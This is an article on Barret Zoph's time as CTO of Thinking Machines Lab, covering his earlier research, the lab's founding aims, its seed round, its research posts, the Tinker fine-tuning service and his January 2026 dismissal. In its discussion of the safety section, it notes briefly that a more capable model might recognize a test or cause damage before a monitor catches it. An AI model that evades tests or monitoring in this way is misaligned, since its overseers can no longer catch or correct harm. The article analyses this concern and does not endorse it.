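# Barret Zoph at Thinking Machines Lab: the launch, the stated goals and what came of them

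## Zoph's earlier work, the February 2025 launch and the seed round

Barret Zoph is a machine learning researcher who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, and was its chief technology officer from its public launch in February 2025 until January 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs the lab, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is its chief scientist. The founders wanted to build AI that more people could understand and adapt to their own purposes, and they promised to publish their research. Investors put in $2 billion before the lab had a product. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and announced in August that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research, according to *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026).

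Zoph said little in public about the lab's strategy. The lab's aims appear mostly in unsigned company texts and Murati's posts, which can't be taken as Zoph's own views.

### Google Brain and OpenAI

Zoph started out in machine translation at the Information Sciences Institute, according to his homepage, *Barret Zoph*, and then spent six years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. He joined through its residency program and quickly made his name there. A neural network is a set of connected layers whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In 2016 people still chose the layout of those layers largely by hand. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a way to design the layout with a second network, called the controller. The controller generated a design piece by piece, choosing the size and then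 the number of filters in one layer before moving to the next. The researchers built and trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on images it had not been trained on, and fed that accuracy back to the controller as a reward, which made designs like the successful ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well.

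On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, the controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar type. This was a small gain for so much hardware, which ran for three to four weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). The survey also says the field became a mainstream research topic with this result. Much of the work that followed aimed to reduce the computing power the search needed.

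Zoph's later work at Google was on the size of language models. An ordinary language model uses all its weights on every token (a word or fragment of a word). In a "mixture of experts" model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which ones process each token. Earlier designs used at least two experts per token because researchers thought the router could not learn without comparing them, but *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used one. The router gives each expert *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the token *x* and picks the expert with the highest. The layer then outputs the chosen expert's result multiplied by its probability, *p<sub>i</sub>(x) · E<sub>i</sub>(x)*. Scaling by the probability keeps the router trainable. Since each token uses only one expert, adding experts adds weights without adding calculation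 per token. The router can send too many tokens to a few experts, so the training objective includes a penalty that is smallest when the load is even.

With this design they trained models of up to a trillion weights and sped up pre-training as much as sevenfold with the same computing resources. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text or other data. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a user's own data or task. They put the code and all the trained models online, so Zoph had shared his work openly well before the lab promised to. Those models would now be called open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their weights. A model can be open-weight even if its training data and code stay private.

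Zoph joined OpenAI in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. His farewell note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprinted in full, recalls building the post-training team "from scratch with John Schulman and others" and then running it. Post-training uses examples, human feedback and rewards to turn a pre-trained model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly, into a useful assistant. It also shapes the model's manner and what it refuses to do. Zoph's homepage lists the team's work as alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search and more, and a profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives nearly the same list. Experience running post-training is clearly useful to a company that wants customers to reshape models.

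Zoph resigned from OpenAI on 25 September 2024, the same day as Murati and Bob McGrew. He expressed no grievance in his note and called leaving a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the three had made their decisions independently.

### The launch

Murati began talking to investors within a month of leaving. People close to her saw no clear product at that stage, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, and she was focused on recruiting. A former OpenAI employee explained the appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

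Schulman came to Thinking Machines by way of Anthropic. He had left OpenAI for its rival in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI had supported such research well. He left Anthropic five months later, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, could not establish why.

On 18 February 2025 Murati announced the company's name, people and aims. She was chief executive, Zoph chief technology officer and Schulman chief scientist, as Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* reported. TechCrunch's report, which the blog Kowatek reposted, wrongly called Zoph OpenAI's former "chief research officer". That was McGrew's job, and Zoph was vice president of research, as Fortune (2024) reported when the two resigned. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab*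 (2025) wrongly called Schulman chief research officer of the new company.

The lab announced 29 employees. Goldman's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (2025) counted "at least seven" from OpenAI, among them Lilian Weng, a former vice president, and the researcher Luke Metz. Reuters put the share at roughly two thirds, a figure that Silicon UK's *Mira Murati AI Startup Launches With Some Familiar Faces* repeated, and Contrary Research counted 20 of about 30. These figures are compatible with Goldman's, which is a minimum. Other employees came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French developer Mistral. Basis Set's *Thinking Machines*, a page by one of the seed investors, lists six founders: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Murati did not announce a product, a timetable or any details of funding.

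### The founding text

The company set out its aims in an unsigned page of a few hundred words on its website. Zoph presumably had a say in it, but nothing in it is identifiably his.

Companies revise such pages, but the version that Thinking Machines Lab had online in July 2026 matches the launch coverage almost everywhere the two overlap. Axios quoted the same sentences on collaboration and the state of the field, Goldman quoted the same mission, and SiliconANGLE quoted the same passages on publishing and infrastructure. The exception is a sentence about "three core foundations" in Silicon UK's report. The later page lacks that sentence but still includes all three foundations (model intelligence, infrastructure, and the ability to handle several media).

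The founders describe three gaps in AI. Scientists' understanding of the most advanced systems lags behind what those systems can do. Knowledge of how to train them is concentrated in a few top laboratories, which weakens public debate and leaves people less able to use AI well. The systems also remain hard for people to fit to their own needs and values. The lab aims to close these gaps by making AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable".

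Of those goals, wider understanding addresses both the scientific lag and the concentration of knowledge, and customization addresses the complaint about fit, but general capability addresses none of the gaps. If capability has advanced faster than understanding, a new laboratory building models "at the frontier of capabilities" could make the problem worse. The founders argue that the most advanced models will bring the largest benefits, such as scientific discoveries, but they do not discuss how fast understanding would have to grow to keep up.

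They propose to counter the concentration of knowledge by publishing their work: "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." They expect this to help the public and improve their own research culture. The plan gives no schedule and does not mention model weights. Axios noted at the time that openness did not necessarily mean open-source models, and SiliconANGLE cited an earlier report that the products would be based on proprietary models. The lab did release an open-weight model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026, as Ghaffary (2026) reported, although the founding text had not committed it to doing so.

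The lab's position on autonomy is milder than some of the coverage suggested. The founders write that "instead of focusing solely on" fully autonomous systems they want to build ones that work with people. The word "solely" leaves room for autonomous systems too. They also emphasize multimodal models, which handle images, sound and other media besides text, because they argue that communicating through several channels preserves more information and better captures what a person means. Axios contrasted the lab with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two other companies started by people from OpenAI, and described those two as more single-mindedly devoted to AI more powerful than humans. The contrast holds for tone but is weaker on substance, since the lab was also aiming for the frontier in science and programming.

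The safety section contains three promises:

- to keep a high safety bar, "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom";
- to share best practices and recipes for building safe systems with the rest of the industry;
- to speed up alignment research elsewhere by releasing code, datasets and model specs, the documents in which a developer sets out how a model should behave.

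SiliconANGLE's report on the launch paraphrased the plan to release safety code. Neither that report nor Axios nor Goldman quoted the line on misuse and freedom, so the 2026 page is the best evidence for its wording.

The founders call their approach to safety empirical and iterative, and they expect techniques for present systems to yield lessons that carry over to stronger ones. The techniques they name are red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, and monitoring after release. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such lessons carry over. Testing today's models produces evidence that theory alone cannot, but a more capable model might recognize a test or do damage before a monitor catches it. The page also sets no threshold of danger at which the lab would hold a model back. It is thin as a safety policy, though the company had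 nothing to release when it was written.

The sharpest conflict in the document is between its promise on misuse and its goal of letting users customize models. The same training methods that teach a model a hospital's vocabulary can teach it to answer requests it used to refuse. The more freedom users have to retrain a model, the less its original safeguards protect against misuse. Open weights make the problem worse, because a developer cannot monitor or recall a copy running on someone else's computer. Altman made this point in July 2025 when he delayed OpenAI's own open-weight model for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat.

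A developer can reduce the conflict by running the customization on its own machines, where staff can at least screen users. The lab did this with its first product, the fine-tuning service Tinker. Publishing a detailed training recipe raises a similar problem, because it is as useful to careless developers as to careful ones. But outside researchers cannot find faults in methods they have never seen, and the founders clearly give that more weight. They do not say how they would decide a case where the two considerations conflicted.

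### The $2 billion seed round

In October 2024, the press reported that Murati was seeking a little over $100 million. By the following spring, the figure was $2 billion for a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding. Murati confirmed the round in a post on 15 July 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led it, and her post named Nvidia, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, AMD and Jane Street among the other investors. Nvidia and AMD make chips used to train AI models, so they were also potential suppliers. The government of Albania, Murati's country of origin, invested $10 million, which required it to amend its 2025 budget.

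The reported valuations of $10 billion and $12 billion probably describe the same price before and after the investment. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave $10 billion explicitly as the value before the investment. Contrary Research gives $12 billion as the value after it, which matches $10 billion plus $2 billion of new cash. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) described a valuation that had "shot up" from $10 billion, though it probably had not changed. On that reading, the investors bought 2/12 of the company, about one sixth. If $12 billion had been the value beforehand, they would have received 2/14, or one seventh.

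The seed investors seem to have received little control. The Information reported in spring 2025, from documents shown to potential investors, that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors four. The Information later reported that this would cover decisions including accepting an offer for the company, approving executives' pay and firing executives. Zoph was an executive, so under these terms Murati could outvote the rest of the board on whether he kept his job. The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the normal votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders with about 1% of the stock. These terms were on offer before the deal closed, and the lab declined to comment on them.

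Investors who spoke to Garfinkle (2025) for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* disagreed about whether this was sensible. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures saw it as a fix for a familiar problem, in which each funding round adds investors to the board until they outnumber the founders. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said someone might invest regardless because the possible loss was limited and the possible gain was a stake in the next Google. If the venture failed, a large company would probably buy the team for a billion or two, and investors usually get their money back first in a sale. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board exists to check major decisions, and that one founder who wins every vote removes the check. His objection is especially strong here because the lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public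 purpose alongside shareholders' returns. If the reported terms stood, Murati would decide how the board weighed the two.

Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the firm's public case for the deal by praising a team "behind ~ every major recent AI research and product breakthrough" and listing reinforcement learning methods, reasoning, Character.AI and ChatGPT. In the statement as VentureBeat quoted it, she did not mention open science, customization or safety.

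Murati's own post was closer to the founding text. She gave no budget, saying only that the money would "accelerate our progress". She wrote that AI should extend individual agency and be distributed as widely and equitably as possible, and she invited people who shared that view to apply. She also made the lab's first commitments with a rough date. She promised a product within a couple of months, with a "significant open source component" for researchers and start-ups building custom models, and said the lab would soon begin to share its best science.

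## The Connectionism blog and the Tinker fine-tuning service, September to December 2025

Thinking Machines Lab opened its research blog, *Connectionism*, on 10 September 2025, eight weeks after Murati said the lab would soon start sharing its best science. Connectionism is an old name for the study of neural networks. The blog's index page describes it only as "Shared science from the team", a weaker commitment than the plan to publish frequently in the lab's founding text.

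The lab published four posts in 2025, by Horace He (10 September), Jeremy Bernstein (26 September), John Schulman (29 September) and Kevin Lu (27 October). Zoph announced the blog in a post of his own, but he is not a named author of any of the four. The index credits three of them to the named author "in collaboration with others at Thinking Machines", so he may have contributed to those. Bernstein's *Modular Manifolds*, the most mathematical of the four, concerns training methods that keep a network's weight matrices within geometric constraints.

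### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, even when researchers run the model on their own machines. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He traced the problem to rounding.

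Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. Horace He shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

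Horace He showed that the varying answers in ordinary use of a language model are not caused by a graphics processor's cores finishing in a different order each time, which was the usual explanation. The cores work at once, but the operations that generate text almost never add numbers in the order in which the cores finish. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, he got exactly the same result each time.

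The order of the additions depends on the number of requests, because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. The different order changes the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between users.

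Most of these differences are too small to change the output, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

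The fix is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Horace He rewrote the three operations that involve long sums: normalization (which rescales a layer's values), matrix multiplication, and attention (which lets a model draw on earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest, because its sums grow with the length of the text and the software has to split them to stay fast. Standard software varies the number of pieces with the load and divides the sum evenly among them. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

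This made the software slower. On a smaller model, the standard version took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with better attention code took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard. Horace He had put little effort into speed, so others could probably reduce the gap.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog entry that he found the argument convincing (Willison, 2025). Within twelve days of the post, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had built a repeatable mode on the lab's code (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's answers, especially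 in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought. Horace He had noted that his results held only for a given set of hardware and software.

Of the four posts, this one contributed the most to wider understanding of AI, though in a narrow sense. It corrected a common mistake about the software that runs models and gave researchers a way to repeat experiments exactly, but it doesn't explain why a model gives one answer rather than another.

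The work also had a use in reinforcement learning, where one program generates outputs and another calculates how to change the weights. If their rounding differs, the model is in effect learning from the outputs of a slightly different model. In one Thinking Machines Lab test, training collapsed partway through when nobody corrected for this. It ran smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, but also when a standard statistical correction was used, so the test does not show that an exact match is necessary. The lab did not immediately build the fix into Tinker. The early *Tinker Documentation* told users that answers would vary even at temperature zero because of batching.

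### When a small addition can replace full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. If *W* is the original matrix, the adapted model uses

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, *r* (the rank) is their shared inner dimension and *α* is a fixed scaling number. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 × 16 numbers and *A* has 16 × 4,096, which makes 131,072 to train, less than 1% of the original.

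LoRA dates from 2021, and its savings were well known, but researchers were less sure how much it reduced quality. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens of text, and found that LoRA learned less but also forgot less. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman examined when LoRA loses no quality. He tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate, the size of each training step, in every condition. Without that search, a badly chosen learning rate could have made either method look worse than it is.

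LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, of the kind common in post-training. It fell behind in three situations:

- when the training data held more information than the added matrices could store;
- in some tests, when each training step used a large batch of examples, a penalty that a higher rank did not remove;
- when he applied it only to a model's attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended, and not to the layers that hold most of the weights.

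In RL, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman's explanation is that the common RL methods he used learn very little from each attempt. A model might write thousands of tokens to solve a problem and receive a single score, which conveys roughly one bit of information. One of his experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 addition to the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to hold that information. He predicted for the same reason that LoRA could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, but he did not test this.

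LoRA also needs about a third less computation per training pass. Full fine-tuning of an *N* by *N* matrix takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to produce the output, *N*² to carry the error signal back through the layer and *N*² to calculate how to change the weights. LoRA keeps the first two and replaces the third with work on the small matrices, which brings the total to 2*N*² + 6*NR* at rank *R*. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 67% of the full cost.

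Other developers reproduced much of this. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small datasets, and confirms that it needs about ten times the learning rate. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with its own free training library, and the pseudonymous developer kalomaze explored the findings using another library, prime-rl, in *RL Learning with LoRA*. The rank-1 result is less settled. Hugging Face tried it on a small model, SmolLM 3, where it "seems to partially hold", according to The Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*.

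The lab's advice on the learning rate was inconsistent. Schulman found a ratio of about ten for every model, but the early documentation told customers to multiply by 32 for the smallest Llama model and by 128 for one with 70 billion weights. Both figures fit a theoretical formula, the model's internal width divided by 2*α*, but Schulman reported in his post that this formula does not match the experiments. A customer who followed the documentation could have used a learning rate several times too high.

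Two days after the post appeared, the lab launched Tinker, which offered only LoRA fine-tuning. The lab therefore had a commercial interest in the post's conclusion that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most cases. But Schulman also described where LoRA fails, and researchers outside the lab have since confirmed the main result.

### Grading a student model token by token

Developers often train a small "student" model with help from a larger "teacher", because a small model is cheaper to run and can run on a company's own computers. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to imitate text the teacher has written. This gives it detailed guidance, but only for situations that occur in the teacher's text. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this by training on the student's own attempts,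 but a single score at the end doesn't show where an attempt went wrong.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu combined the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then calculates how probable it would have found each token in that answer. The penalty for a token is

log *p*<sub>student</sub> − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. The average penalty over the student's outputs is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. In Lu's example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed predictably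 from the earlier text.

Lu credits on-policy distillation to earlier researchers, including Alibaba's Qwen team. That team had reported that the method scored 74.4% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after 1,800 hours of graphics processor time, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920 hours. Lu's replication started from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model that scored 60% after being trained to imitate 400,000 worked answers. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%.

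Lu estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than further imitation would have. The lower figure applies if the teacher's worked answers already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Both depend on Lu's projection from the earlier trend that imitation would need 2 million examples to reach 70%. Lu did not train a model on that many. On-policy distillation also needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it can copy a skill efficiently but can't replace the search by which RL finds a new one.

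The second experiment is closer to the lab's goal of customization. Lu trained a Qwen model on the company's internal documents, then measured its knowledge of them and how well it still followed instructions. The last row shows the effect of using the original model as the teacher.

| Model | Knowledge of company documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
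| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Teaching the model new facts damaged behavior its developers had trained into it, and distillation repaired most of the damage without making it forget the facts. Distillation from the original model might also restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, but Lu tested only instruction following.

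Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that a related method, self-distillation, reduced accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms across five reasoning models. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher after seeing extra information, such as the solution to a problem. Lu's teachers had no such information, so this finding does not contradict his results, but it is evidence against assuming that a teacher model with more information will always help.

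### Tinker

The lab announced Tinker on 1 October 2025, as Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, reported. It is a programming interface for fine-tuning open-weight models on the lab's computers. A large model needs many graphics processors working together, and coordinating them is specialist work that most university groups and small companies can't easily do. With Tinker, a customer writes a short Python program on an ordinary computer and sends instructions over the internet. Four operations do most of the work:

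- `forward_backward` runs the model on the customer's data and calculates how each trainable number should change to improve the result;
- `optim_step` applies those changes;
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state;
- `save_state` stores a copy from which training can resume.

For simple training on examples, a customer repeats the first two calls. For RL, the customer's program also calls `sample` to get the model's attempts, scores them and feeds the scores back in. Customers choose the data, the scoring and the training method, and the lab schedules the work and recovers from hardware failures. Many fine-tuning services accept a dataset and return a finished model, while Tinker exposes the individual steps. This control suits researchers who want to try new training methods but is less convenient for everyone else.

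LoRA makes the service cheaper to run. Since the original weights never change, the lab can share the same computers among many customers' training runs and keep only a small set of added matrices for each. But LoRA also limits what customers can do. In its early documentation, the lab capped the rank at 128 and warned that LoRA would do much worse than full fine-tuning on datasets of billions of tokens. For example, a hospital could use Tinker to teach a model to write notes in its house style, but it would be a poor way to train one on an entire medical library. The lab listed full fine-tuning among the features it expected to add.

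The same documentation lists eight Qwen3 models and six from Meta's Llama 3 series, ranging from 1 billion to 235 billion weights. The lab had no model of its own to offer. Customers could download the weights they had trained and run them elsewhere. The lab also released the *Tinker Cookbook*, a free library of training programs that includes Lu's distillation method. This was presumably the "open source component" Murati had promised in July, though the training system itself remained private. Together AI, a cloud computing company, has since built a training server with a compatible interface, according to its *Client SDK Overview*. This gives customers some protection against being tied to one supplier.

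Groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley used Tinker before its launch for work including theorem proving and chemical reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used it to train a model on problems in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its overseers. These projects fit the founders' aim of giving more people the means to study and adapt advanced models. They are weaker evidence that Tinker gave the wider public those means, because customers still had to know how to program and design a training run.

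Tinker was free at first and available only through a waitlist, and Thinking Machines Lab planned to start charging within weeks. A waitlist lets a company choose its customers, but the lab's launch announcement gave no admission criteria and described no vetting. The lab ended the waitlist on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). "Everybody can use Tinker now," the lab wrote in *Tinker*, again without mentioning any checks on users or their purposes. The same update added two Qwen models that accept images and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion weights.

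The lab could still have screened customers without announcing it, or monitored their training until they downloaded the results. The added risk was smaller than if the lab had released a new model, because the models on Tinker were already public and anyone with enough hardware could retrain them. Tinker reduced the hardware and skill needed to retrain them, for harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

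## Zoph's public statements and his departure, February 2025 to August 2026

When Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, Zoph had been chief technology officer for ten months and had said almost nothing in public about the company. Two short posts about its releases are nearly all that has been found. No launch-day post, interview, hiring notice or essay by him about the lab has been found, nor any remark about safety there or about releasing model weights. His longest statements about the lab, from January 2026, are about how he lost his job.

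### What Zoph said while he worked there

On 28 January 2025, three weeks before the launch, Zoph and Schulman gave a public seminar at Stanford on the making of ChatGPT. According to the abstract in Stanford HAI's *John Schulman and Barret Zoph* (2025), they planned to cover fine-tuning a model for conversation, alignment problems and large-scale deployment, and to finish with open problems that included ethics and factual accuracy. The listing described Schulman as a researcher at Anthropic and Zoph as a vice president at OpenAI, though Zoph had resigned four months earlier. Murati had recruited both men by then, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company, *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026).

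This abstract is the closest thing to a statement by Zoph on safety from that period. He and Schulman listed alignment among the practical problems of post-training, which fits the empirical approach in the lab's founding text. But they wrote the abstract jointly about work at OpenAI, and Zoph made no promise in it about what he would do next.

Zoph's first known comment on the lab's work came seven months after the launch. When *Connectionism* opened on 10 September 2025, he described its first post as "one of many to follow". The lab kept publishing, but released only three more posts that year. Zoph did not say how often the lab would publish, and he did not repeat the founding text's plan to release papers and code.

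In October, after the lab launched Tinker, he posted that he wanted to see what the community would do with it. The post fits the goal of letting more people customize AI, but he made no commitments in it and did not address who should have access or how the lab would deal with misuse. In both posts he was promoting a company release, as a senior employee would, and it is unclear from either whether he thought the company was on the right course.

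He may also have had less say over that course than his title suggests. According to The Independent's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, he returned from a break in July 2025 to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Zoph told the Journal that managers often go back to individual technical work, and that he had done so for two months and had taken part in several projects. If those two months began in July, they ended around the time the blog opened. His position as chief technology officer is therefore not enough reason to credit him with the lab's 2025 output or blame him for its omissions.

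### The $50 billion talks and the dispute over direction

By November 2025 the lab was discussing a new funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Veeravalli. That is roughly 4.2 times its $12 billion valuation after the seed round. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* put the increase at more than five times, which is correct only if the starting point is the $10 billion valuation before the seed investment and the new valuation was somewhat above $50 billion. The comparison with $12 billion is more useful because it tracks the share price. A seed investor's shares would have become worth 4.2 times as much if the $50 billion excluded the new investment, or 3.75 times as much (45/12) if it included, say, $5 billion of new money.

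The lab had one product to justify that price. The Decoder reported that it planned to release its own models and a consumer voice assistant in 2026, but the lab had said little publicly about how it would make money.

In its account of the founders' disagreement, The New York Times reported that Zoph, his co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a leading researcher at the lab, had become "deeply unhappy" with the company's direction in less than a year (the story's opening also circulated as Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on the edge*). The lab was behind OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at the price it wanted. They had urged Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying the lab, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but neither led to a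 deal.

If this account is right, three of the people who had followed Murati were unhappy by the end of 2025 that her company was slow to release products. This was almost the reverse of the complaint that had helped her recruit. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee said she appealed to researchers because OpenAI was forcing them to do product work. The two complaints are compatible, since a researcher can dislike product deadlines and still worry that a company without products will run out of money or influence. None of the three men is on record explaining what he wanted the lab to build.

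Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, reported some evidence for and against the story of a dispute over direction. An unnamed former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's employees described frustration inside the company about "the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but added that the company had recently resolved those problems. The researcher thought the departures had more to do with money, because OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. Kahn and Goldman also suggested that young laboratories struggle to get enough computing power, though they had no evidence that this drove Zoph out.

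No report traces the quarrel to openness, customization or safety, the subjects of the lab's public promises. The outcome could still have affected those promises, because a buyer such as Meta would have controlled what the lab published and which models it released, and the founding text might not have bound the new owner.

According to Veeravalli, Zoph said he approached Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025, soon after another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta. Zoph also posted about Tinker that month. He, Metz and Schoenholz later held talks with both OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

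On Monday 12 January 2026, Schoenholz asked Murati to meet with the three of them. They told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that she give Zoph the final say over technical decisions, according to Veeravalli. The Journal's sources gave a similar account. They said that Zoph and two others argued he should have more decision-making power, and that Murati responded by asking why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months.

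The proposal would have changed who ran the lab's research, so it is the clearest sign that the dispute was about more than pay. The three men may have been making a last attempt to fix a company they preferred to stay at, or they may have already decided to leave. Three months of talks with OpenAI are consistent with either. If the terms reported for the seed round still applied, only Murati could have granted the request in practice, because her vote on the board outweighed everyone else's.

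### The dismissal of 14 January 2026

Murati fired Zoph two days later. She announced it at an all-hands meeting that Wednesday, and during the meeting Metz and Schoenholz separately posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting. This account comes from one person who spoke to The Information.

Murati gave no public reason for Zoph's departure. At 4:13 p.m. she wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with him and that Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used machine learning software PyTorch, would replace him. Less than an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026), she wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks".

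What Murati told her staff is known only at second hand, and the versions differ:

- One unnamed person told The Information that she said the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". The technology publication Core Memory reported the same phrase, as Kahn and Goldman noted.
- The person who described the all-hands meeting to The Information gave the reasons as poor performance and speaking with competitors.
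- The Journal reported an internal statement in which she cited problems with both his performance and his conduct, according to The Independent.

Zoph disputed this, telling the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited to him "any performance reasons or any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for his dismissal, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

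Read literally, the two sides contradict each other less than the headlines implied. Zoph's denial is about the reasons the company gave him, and the reports about Murati are about what she told her staff, so she could have given employees a reason she never gave Zoph. She could also have been unhappy with his work for months and decided to act only when she heard he might leave. If the Journal's sources described her question at the Monday meeting correctly, it was a complaint to his face about his performance. But she asked it two days before the dismissal, so it doesn't show that she gave him poor performance as the reason for dismissing him.

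Unnamed executives at the lab said that Zoph's performance declined after he returned in July, according to Veeravalli. Zoph, speaking on the record, pointed to his projects as an individual contributor and said he took time off in the winter for family reasons. Neither side has published anything that would let an outsider judge his work.

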